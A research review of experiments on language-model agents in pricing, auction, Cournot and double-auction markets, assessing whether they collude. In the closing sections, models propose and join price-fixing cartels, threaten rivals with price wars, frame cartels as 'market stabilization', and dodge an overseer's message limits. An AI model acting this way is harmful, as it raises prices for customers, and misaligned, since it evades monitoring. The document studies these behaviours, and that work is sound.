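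With GPT-5-mini, differences between sellers again lowered prices, but from $2.31, a price so high that it had reduced the patient sellers' own profits. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the price to $2.00, and unequal data lowered it to $2.09. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as weaker collusion. Yet two sellers who both charge $2.00 make almost the monopoly profit, over $9 more each than at $2.31, so the lower price doesn't clearly show that collusion weakened.

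Bichler and colleagues give another reason to doubt that diversity reliably protects customers. In their winner-takes-all market, they paired a language-model agent that saw all past prices with one that could not see its rival's prices and gave probabilities for different prices instead of naming a single price. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raised it again. The two prices never settled, but both stayed above cost. Their agents also used high prices to get simple programs that only ever undercut to raise their own prices.

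### More sellers

Collusion should get harder as sellers are added, as in the bakery example. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices rose when a third seller joined and fell when a fourth and fifth did. Their percentages are misleading because the competitive price itself falls as sellers are added. The next table uses the correct benchmark for each market, calculated from the same demand formula.

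| Sellers | Actual price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

The lowest of the five sellers' prices was therefore 15% above the competitive price, not 3%. Keppo and colleagues are right that these markets never settled, but prices were not close to competitive.

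The three-seller price of $2.00 is exactly the monopoly price with these parameters, so the result looks like perfect collusion. But $2.00 is also a round number, and one agent justified it by saying that it matched what competitors charged. Changing the product's cost to $1.07, say, would show whether the agents had found the monopoly price or just a convenient number.

Lee cites laboratory work by Huck and others as confirming that human sellers, as the theory predicts, find collusion harder to sustain when there are more of them. The DeepSeek sellers fit this pattern from three sellers upwards but not from two to three. The pattern also depends on the model. Lee's four Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers reached a price index of 0.80, almost twice what Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek sellers reached in a market with the same parameters.

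People and language models may be more alike in how they reach high prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), human sellers each chose a pricing algorithm before a series of market rounds and could not change it until the series ended. Average prices were highest in a version that offered them a tit-for-tat algorithm, which copies the rival's last move. Advice from a language model did not raise prices further. The increases came mostly from higher starting prices and more lenient algorithms, and prices then stayed roughly constant.

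Some working managers, like language models, try to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues describe research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Managers with lower cognitive skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how profitable it was. In practice, they also charged less and fought more price wars.

### Models from different developers

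Lee mainly studied what happens when the sellers in one market run different models. Using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano, Lee tested every pair of models, with two sellers running each, and a market with one seller running each of the four. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The third column of the table averages the profit indices that the models achieved in markets where every seller ran the same model.

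| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of single-model markets | Profit index by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | Claude 0.95, Gemini 0.88 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | DeepSeek 0.87, Gemini 0.59 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | DeepSeek 0.39, Claude 0.27 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
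| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

Mixing models did not significantly reduce collusion overall. The mixed markets scored 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40 (p = 0.38). Pairings with Gemini scored higher than the average of the two models' single-model markets, and pairings without it scored lower. These individual effects are uncertain. After a correction for seven comparisons, only the drop in the market with all four models is significant, and only on one of the two tests Lee used. The result for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the two batches of runs, from −0.30 to +0.43.

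Lee attributes the pattern to the sellers' opening prices. Gemini opens with the highest price, and both Gemini and Claude soon respond very little to their rivals, so prices in markets that include Gemini tend to settle at a higher level.

This fits the data, but the strongest case probably has a second cause. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of $3.00, which is above the monopoly price. When half the sellers were Claude, which opened at $2.50, only one run in 20 ended that far above it. Claude's presence seems to have kept the Gemini sellers from getting stuck at their own opening price, which helps explain why this pairing earned more than either model did alone.

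Prices settled in 102 of the 120 runs without GPT-5 nano, but in only 11 of the 100 runs with it. The model usually kept prices from settling because it repeatedly moved its own price towards its rivals' prices, and they changed theirs in response.

The seller that keeps prices high tends to earn less than those that follow it. In the markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers $1.79. That six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the monopoly gain from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

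There are simpler explanations for Gemini's pricing than a group objective that led it to give up its own profit. It set its high opening price before it had any rival prices to respond to, so that price can't have been a response to the group's needs. It also gained from the high price it supported. Its profit index of 0.59 is lower than its partner's, but far higher than the 0 it would have had under competition.

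Retaliation did not protect these prices either. After period 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. At the average prices above, a DeepSeek seller makes about $19.70 per period. By cutting its price to $1.51, it could have made about $25.70 in the next period, probably without an immediate response. The DeepSeek sellers may have overestimated the risk of a price war or missed the opportunity. Either way, high prices without enforcement are closer to what Calvano and colleagues called spurious collusion than to textbook collusion.

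### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler pricing experiment with three to eight agents. The agents all had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices within three rounds. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without direct messages, using a public board that listed everyone's offers.

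Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion. The second is hard to judge because Anthropic gives no prices or profits for those runs. Sellers with equal costs and similar products would also charge the same price under perfect competition, so matching prices alone don't show that customers paid too much.

Anthropic explains that copies act alike because agents running the same model differ only in their context and the software around them. When those are also similar, the agents often make the same choice, even from thousands of options. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents with no guidance on subject matter repeatedly gave their first short story the same title.

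Two copies of a model that choose the same price at the same time can look as if they have an understanding, but their similarity doesn't reliably benefit the group. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. A shared tendency can therefore keep prices high in one setting and undermine cooperation in another, whereas a shared aim should have helped the agents in both.

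### How a shared leaning could raise prices

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) model a shared tendency mathematically. Two sellers ask the same language model what to charge, and it recommends either a high or a low price. In each round the language model leans high with probability θ and low otherwise, and this leaning is the same for both sellers. Each seller's recommendation matches the leaning with probability ρ, independently of the other seller's. Cao and Hu call ρ the output fidelity. It is 1 when the recommendations always match the leaning and 0.5 when they are unrelated to it.

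The profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2 that measures how attractive high prices are. With r = 1.5, both sellers make 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller makes 1.5 and the low-priced one makes 3.5. A seller therefore makes 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the other seller does.

The developer occasionally retrains the model on the sellers' results. If high recommendations earned more on average than low ones, θ goes up, and otherwise it goes down. Suppose θ starts at one half and ρ is 0.9. The two sellers then receive the same recommendation 82% of the time, so the average profits are

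high: 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73
low: 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27.

High recommendations seem to work better, and retraining makes the model favor high prices more often. With ρ at 0.7, however, the sellers receive the same recommendation only 58% of the time. The averages become 2.37 for high recommendations and 2.63 for low ones, and retraining instead pushes the model towards low prices.

The switch between these two cases happens at a fidelity of

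ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r)/r)),

which is about 0.79 for r = 1.5. Below this threshold, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, two outcomes are stable, and the starting point decides between them. With ρ at 0.9, a model that begins with θ below about 0.08 drifts to always leaning low. From any higher starting point, it settles at a θ of about 0.92, where each seller gets a high recommendation roughly 84% of the time. The occasional low prices could make the pattern harder to detect. At perfect fidelity, every starting point between 0 and 1 leads to high prices.

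This applies to a model retrained on a very large number of rounds. With smaller batches, chance can move the model from one outcome to the other. Cao and Hu therefore argue that retraining less often, and so on larger batches, makes collusion more certain if the model starts on the collusive side.

The retraining step treats correlation as cause. A seller that receives a high recommendation usually earns well because its rival received one too, not because its own high price was a good choice. Neither seller threatens the other or takes the other into account. As with Tian's shared optimiser, the push towards joint profit comes from a process that learns from both sellers' records at once.

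The retraining half of the model can't explain the prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments, because the services they used don't train on queries like theirs. Cao and Hu argue that retraining could matter in practice, since several AI companies now train on customers' conversations by default, and firms tend to choose settings that make a model's answers more predictable. But real sellers send the model different instructions and market histories, and some overrule its advice. Both lower the effective fidelity, and nobody knows whether it would fall below the threshold.

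### Prices in real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software not based on language models. Assad and co-authors compared stations before and after adoption. According to Cao and Hu's summary, margins in markets with two competing stations rose by 28% when both had adopted the software. Lee reports that margins did not rise when only one had. The margin is only part of the pump price, so the price drivers paid rose by a much smaller percentage.

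Margins rose only when both stations adopted the programs, which suggests that the increase came from the programs' interaction and not simply from better pricing by each station. This is consistent with the programs retaliating against each other, but also with two similar programs making the same mistake. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by forcing a price cut in a simulation, which they can't easily do at a real petrol station.

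Other field evidence is less direct. Fish and colleagues cite Adams and others, who found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Lee cites Musolff, who found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Neither study isolates the effect of language models.

Firms have begun to use language models for pricing, although most of the figures describe trials and plans. Cao and Hu cite a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 90% of retail executives at Fortune 500 companies had begun experimenting with generative AI, with pricing and promotions among the priorities. They also cite a forecast that 55% of European retailers would pilot generative AI for dynamic pricing by 2025. Besides the companies named earlier, Anthropic has tried letting Claude set prices in a small real shop.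 Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

Many of these systems also leave the final decision to a person. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs where an agent connects to a shop's stock and pricing systems and prepares price changes for an operator to approve. An operator who rejects a price that looks too high could break a pattern that two models would otherwise sustain. The pattern would continue if the operator approved everything or avoided price wars as much as GPT-4 does.

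## Bidding agents and quantity-setting agents

In almost every experiment so far, sellers posted prices and customers chose among them. Many markets follow other rules. Advertisers bid for space on web pages, oil producers decide how much to pump, and stock exchanges match buyers with sellers. Experiments with these rules test whether the earlier results depend on sellers posting prices.

### Two bidders for one item

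In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays its own bid. Suppose an item is worth $10 to each of two bidders. If one bids $7, the other can win with $7.01, and they keep outbidding each other until both bid about $10 and neither makes a profit. Bidders therefore collude by holding bids down, rather than by holding prices up as sellers do.

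Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran this auction with pairs of Q-learning programs, in 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. The average bid ended up at 24% of the item's value. Each program kept only a running score for each possible bid and no record of its rival's last bid, so it could not punish a rival for bidding higher. Bids stayed low partly because, as in the pricing markets, a program updated only the score of the option it had just chosen. After a pair moved from 30% of the value up to 40%, the scores for 30% still reflected the time when both bid 30%, so the pair tended to drift back down. When Banchio and Skrzypacz also told the programs the lowest bid that would have won, that information showed that 30% would now lose, and bids rose to the competitive level.

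Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same auction in March 2024, and told the agents the lowest winning bid each time. They did 24 runs of 300 periods, with items worth $1, $3.20 or $10. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority, as in the pricing experiments, and then added one of two true statements, neither of which mentioned cooperation. Agents given prompt A1 were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits "when you win", while those given A2 were reminded that higher bids are more likely to win.

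Agents with A1 kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit per auction, and agents with A2 kept 0.6%. One of the two bidders always wins, so their combined profit is the item's value minus the winning bid. The winner therefore paid an average of about 77% of the value under A1 and 99% under A2. Two bidders who colluded perfectly would bid almost nothing and each keep half the value on average, so the profit-gain index is 0.23 for A1 and 0.01 for A2.

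In the pricing experiment, GPT-4 sellers charged supracompetitive prices under both prompts, and the wording affected only how high those prices were. In the auction, changing one clause removed nearly the whole effect. Nobody told the A1 agents to collude, but the auction doesn't support the stronger claim that a plain request for profit is enough, because both prompts added a hint and the agents bid accordingly. Fish and colleagues report no auctions with the shared opening alone, so A1 may have lowered bids from their usual level, or A2 may have raised them.

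A firm that compared the two prompts' past results might well choose A1, which earned about 19 times as much. That advantage probably depends on the rival using A1 too, since a rival bidding close to full value would win nearly every auction. The GPT-5.2 replication covered only pricing, so nobody has shown that a newer model reacts to the two hints the same way.

### Bidding low out of habit

Low bids could also be a habit unrelated to the rival. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested for this kind of error in one-off second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Because there is no later auction, bidders also have no future cooperation to protect.

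The models still bid too little. With three bidders and values between $0 and $49, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. GPT-4o's shortfall was about 13% of the average value of $24.50. People usually bid too much in these auctions.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price, asking each agent at every step whether to stay in or drop out. The best strategy and its outcome are the same in both formats, but GPT-4o's shortfall fell to $0.50 and Gemma's to $0.30. If the agents had been deliberately keeping prices low for all the bidders, they could have continued to do so by dropping out early, so the low sealed bids were more likely mistakes.

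Habit can't be the whole explanation for Fish and colleagues' result, because the A2 agents bid almost their full value. The A1 agents also had 300 periods to learn that a slightly higher bid would win. If both were bidding $7.70 on a $10 item, one that moved to $7.71 would raise its profit from $1.15 to $2.29. The A1 agents may have held back because they feared a bidding war, or because the hint had taught them to think of high bids as costly. Forcing one agent to outbid the other, as Tran and Yu forced price cuts, would help separate these explanations.

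### Choosing quantities instead of prices

In the Cournot model, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price, so they collude by holding back output. For example, two firms might each make a product for $50 a unit and sell every unit for 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total number of units they produce. If each makes 25 units, the price is $75 and each earns $625. If one firm raises its output to 37.5 units while the other stays at 25, the price falls to $68.75, but the first firm earns $703 because it sells more. The firms reach a point where neither can gain by changing its own output only when both make about 33.3 units. The price is then $66.67 and each earns $556.

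With two products, firms can also collude by taking one each, which competition lawyers call market division. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied this by pairing two copies of the same model. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Both products had the demand formula above. In the main version, each firm could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. The agents played 50 rounds, could see the previous 15, and kept notes, but they could not communicate with each other.

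In a GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as typical, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product. They measured the harm with consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The surplus was 73% of its competitive level. That result corresponds to sales of about 62 units of each product at about $69.

### Market division or ordinary specialisation

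Firms with different costs should specialise to some extent even without colluding. A bakery with a good bread oven and a bad cake oven, for example, will mostly sell bread. The table shows how much specialisation competition alone would produce in Lin and colleagues' market. The concentration index is the sum of the two firms' squared market shares in a product, and runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a single seller.

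| Outcome | Units of cheaper and dearer product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Concentration index | Consumer surplus relative to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Complete division at the monopoly price | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lopsided production | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

Under competition, a firm would still make a substantial amount of the product that costs it more to produce. If its rival made 60 units of that product, the firm could enter with 20 units and earn an extra $200 in that round. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain staying out, but staying out makes sense if the firm expects the rival to respond by entering the firm's own market. If the punishment is permanent competition, staying out is more profitable for any discount factor above 0.36.

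Lin and colleagues observed that agents did not re-enter a product they had left, and inferred that the agents understood the risk of retaliation. This is plausible, and one GPT-4.1 agent wrote that it would watch for "sudden retaliation". But the researchers did not force an agent to re-enter to see what its rival would do. One Claude agent wrote in its notes that re-entry had become profitable because its rival had lowered output, which is how a competitor would reason.

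The prompt told agents that producing very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high", so an agent that dropped its $50 product could have been following this advice. But the prompt also urged agents to try changes of 15 to 20 units after settling on a strategy. That is about the size of the most profitable re-entry, so an agent that did so should have discovered the extra profit.

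The best evidence for market division comes from a run in which the costs were $49 and $50. At those costs, competing firms would hardly specialise, each making about 35 units of one product and 33 of the other, yet the GPT-4.1 agents reached what Lin and colleagues call a collusive outcome. The one-dollar difference can't explain that outcome, although it may have helped the agents settle on who took which product.

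A high concentration index does not by itself establish collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms in Lin and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In the last row of the table, which uses this pattern, the market looks thoroughly divided, but each firm earns slightly less than under competition and customers pay almost $6 less per unit. Lin and colleagues likewise found that many of the six newer models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm consumers.

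Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. Without any rules against collusion, 50% of 90 runs fell into their "severe" category. Mixed pairs divided the market about as much as same-model pairs, so the division does not depend on both agents being the same model. But the categories are based on how specialised the firms are and how concentrated each product is, not on prices or profits. By their formula, the 80-and-5 pattern would count as severe. The 50% is therefore good evidence that newer models also specialise far more than competition requires, but weaker evidence that customers overpaid.

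### Markets with traders on both sides

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets an asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. The competitive price is the one at which buyers want as many units as sellers want to sell. In laboratory experiments in the 1960s, the economist Vernon Smith found that human traders reach it. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) describes this convergence as remarkably reliable, even when there are few traders and they know nothing about overall supply and demand.

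Language models do worse. ChatGPT-4.0 traders failed to reach the competitive price in an early attempt, *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024). In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with newer models and no messages between traders. Each of the 11 buyers knew only the most it could pay, and each of the 11 sellers knew only the least it could accept. These limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25. With these limits, the competitive outcome is six trades at $2.00. A session had five rounds of up to 300 turns, and in each turn one randomly chosen trader could make an offer.

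The table compares the last round of ten sessions per model with Smith's result. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 0.67 |
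| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 0.91 |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the competitive outcome. Struski and colleagues warn against reading much into the smaller model's success, since they didn't design the experiment to compare model sizes. The larger GPT-5.4 failed mainly because its traders usually improved on the best offer by a single cent and waited until the gap between bids and asking prices had almost closed before trading. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 steps, a third of the turns in a round, so time often ran out before traders could make profitable trades.

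### Telling poor convergence from collusion

Prices above the competitive level suggest collusion only if the same traders would reach that level without colluding. Struski and colleagues point out that researchers can't assume this of language models. They also object to treating repeated one-cent price cuts as a sign of collusion, because their own traders made such cuts while following other traders' visible offers.

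In the Gemini market, a failure to make valuable trades could easily be mistaken for collusion. In the fourth round, the average price was $2.26 and there were only 3.3 trades. A cartel of sellers would also produce high prices and low sales. But a perfect cartel would make the four most valuable trades at $2.50. Its members would earn $5.50 in total, compared with $3.75 under competition, and efficiency would still be 0.93 because the cartel gives up only the least valuable trades. Efficiency in the Gemini market was 0.58 because valuable trades were not happening. Buyers and sellers together gained about $4.35, so the sellers would have earned less than a perfect cartel even if they had taken all of it.

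Sellers who collude should push the price up consistently, but the average price in the GPT-5.4 markets was $1.87 in the second round, $2.13 in the fourth and $1.82 in the fifth. Collusion could explain these errors only if the buyers colluded in the second round, the sellers in the fourth and the buyers again in the fifth. These traders also gave away profit at the start, because whichever side made its first offer second almost always opened exactly at its own limit, where a trade would earn it nothing.

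With GPT-5.4 mini, the price was above $2.00 in every round. This looks more like collusion among sellers, but a difference in haggling style is a simpler explanation. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. Buyers who concede faster will pay more even if no seller takes the other sellers into account. The price also fell from $2.33 to $2.13 over the five rounds, and efficiency rose to 0.91, so the traders seem to have been learning to compete.

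A control group avoids much of this difficulty. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared sellers that could message each other with sellers that could not, and found significantly more collusion among those that could. Poor haggling should affect both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Longer rounds would be another useful check. If prices moved to $2.00 once traders had enough turns, then the time limit caused the earlier prices.

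### When the prompt recommends cooperation

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents based on Gemini Pro learned to keep their bids low together. In the game, two agents share a resource in proportion to their bids, and each pays its bid whatever share it gets. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent, the competitive bid is 0.5. Each agent then gets half the resource, worth 1, and has 0.5 left after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has 0.9 left.

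The agents cut their bids, in one case to 0.1 and 0.2 by the second round, but the prompt had instructed them to. Under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", it explained that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor. It then set the goal of a "low-bid cooperation state", suggested a very low bid as a signal, and advised the agent to match a low-bidding opponent and punish one that took advantage. One agent's reasoning in the third round cited the "Key Insight" by name. This result shows that the model can carry out a collusive strategy it has been given. It does not count as emergent collusion, because the experiment did not test whether the model would come up with such a strategy on its own.

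When Yao and colleagues instead asked agents to maximise profit in the current round only, play moved to the competitive outcome. When they asked agents to maximise total profit over all rounds, without the strategic advice, the agents recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on their opening moves.

In one Cournot game, two agents reduced their output from the competitive 5 units each to 3.75, the level that maximises joint profit. Yao and colleagues suggest that such agents give weight to each other's payoffs as well as their own, which would be close to a group objective. But in the ninth round one agent raised its output to 4.5 units, and in the final round an agent produced exactly the quantity that was best for itself. This suggests that the agents had cooperated to protect their own later profits, a motive that disappears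 as the game ends. An agent that valued the joint payoff for its own sake would have had no reason to stop cooperating then.

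## Markets where agents can send messages

When agents can only react to each other's prices, bids or output, a researcher has to infer why prices stay high. If the agents can also write to each other, they can propose a minimum price, agree to it, and complain when one of them breaks it. Economists call this explicit collusion, and the messages are direct evidence of it. Researchers still have to check whether the agreement raised prices and whether anyone kept to it.

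### Sellers with and without messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal and co-authors compared markets with and without messages between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Every agent was instructed to secure the most profit for its own company. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round. In ten others, sellers could not send messages. The prompt gave no purpose for the messages.

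When sellers could send messages, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and moved closer together. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The table shows the prices at which lots sold in these two conditions and in three others described below. The last column gives the number of lots sold, out of a possible 150. This is only a rough estimate, because it is calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin.

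| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, pressure and an overseer | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could send messages got about $3 more per lot but earned a quarter less in total, because they sold far fewer lots. The profit gap is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for sellers without messages runs from $385 to $919, but these results don't suggest that messaging raised profits.

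It also isn't clear that the sellers charged more than the competitive price. Agrawal and co-authors use $90 as the competitive price, which is the midpoint between $80 and $100. But supply equals demand at any price in that range, because all five buyers want to buy one lot and all five sellers want to sell one. At an average price of $90.52, the sellers got slightly more than half of the gain from trade on average, which stubborn bargaining could produce without collusion.

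The sellers' private reasoning is better evidence of coordination. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read this reasoning and rated each seller's tendency to coordinate from 1 to 4. The ratings were significantly higher in the sessions with messages. The rater did not see the messages, but sellers who had received some probably discussed them in their reasoning, which could have raised the ratings. GPT-4.1-mini also rated 500 rounds ten times each and gave nearly the same ratings every time, so its ratings were consistent, though they may not have been accurate.

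In a separate set of sessions, the researchers varied the sellers' model and used buyers from both models. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and sold at $91.44 on average, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers more readily lowered their asking prices to get a trade and sold at $88.63. Groups of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers sold at $89.37 and earned the most, $638. The uncertainty ranges overlap for both prices and profits. GPT-4.1 sellers earned $603, compared with $451 in the earlier sessions with messages, and apparently only the buyers had changed, so the buyers may affect profits as much as the sellers' model does.

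### Pressure from above

In the pressure condition, the sellers' prompt included a message from their company's CEO. The message said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission any seller that did not keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose to $96.26, and the sellers' reasoning showed strong coordination from the start. In one session, nobody had traded by the tenth round, yet a seller told the others that "seller unity continues to be our strongest tool for maximizing profits".

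The CEO's message had changed what each seller was trying to achieve. A seller that sold one lot at $99 would have a higher average price than one that sold 30 lots at $90, even though it would make a profit of $19 instead of $300. Each seller therefore had its own reason to hold out for a high price, whatever the others did, even if giving up sales to keep a coalition together could look like serving the group. Agrawal and co-authors also raise the possibility that pressure, without any collusion, made sellers reluctant to lower their prices.

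In the overseer condition, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone who colluded. If the overseer, another language model, gave a round its highest collusion score, the sellers could send no more than five characters per message from then on. Some complied, but others sent a downward arrow or the word "wait". Coordination and prices fell. When the prompt contained both the warning and the CEO's message, prices stayed at about $96, so the CEO's pressure had more effect than the threat of losing a licence.

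### A model as the judge of collusion

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* covers many more models, using an auction benchmark by Lech Mazur. Three buyers and three sellers trade for eight rounds by submitting sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and asking price. The prompt describes each agent as an execution algorithm whose only goal is to maximise its cumulative profit. Agents may message buyers and sellers through a channel that the prompt compares to WhatsApp, or stay silent.

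Many of the agents used the message channel to fix prices. A Grok 4 seller proposed taking turns at the highest bid, and a Claude Sonnet 4 seller reported that the group had pushed the price from 66 to 83. OpenAI's o3 model then read the record of each game and gave it an "illegality score" out of 10. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, o3 itself in 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%.

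These percentages depend entirely on what o3 counts as illegal, and some of its judgements look wrong. In one version of the game, sellers could not write to each other, so they could not agree a minimum price by message, but o3 still gave scores of 9 and 10. In the game that scored 10, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while it asked 14, so that they would trade at 32 and undercut the other sellers. The high bid and low asking price were meant to ensure that the auction matched them with each other. A private deal like this might break an exchange's rules, but competition is supposed to encourage sellers to beat their rivals by offering buyers a good price.

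The score also doesn't measure harm. A seller that keeps proposing a minimum price nobody follows could score as high as one that runs a successful cartel. If several judges, including people who know competition law, scored the same games, their scores would show how much of the ranking reflects o3's own standards. Comparing games with and without messages would show whether the messages affected prices. The messages do show that models from several developers will propose price-fixing without being prompted to, but the ranking of the models is much less reliable.

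### Vending-Bench Arena through 2026

The longest-running record of explicit collusion comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. According to its instructions, only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade and cooperate, but each is scored on its own balance.

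In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement without anyone suggesting it. It recruited all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to a summary by the website Claude World.

Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models. In one run, it considered whether a rival might use the simulation's reporting tool against it, then concluded that no rule banned price coordination, agreed to coordinate and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed prices. When it refused to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

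In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined price cartels in an earlier round. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 calling price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later in the same run considering a deal that it could present as "market stabilization". Despite proposing cartels, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals.

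Five games are very few, so Andon Labs also used other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But its emails were also more than twice as likely as Opus 4.8's to be about coordination.

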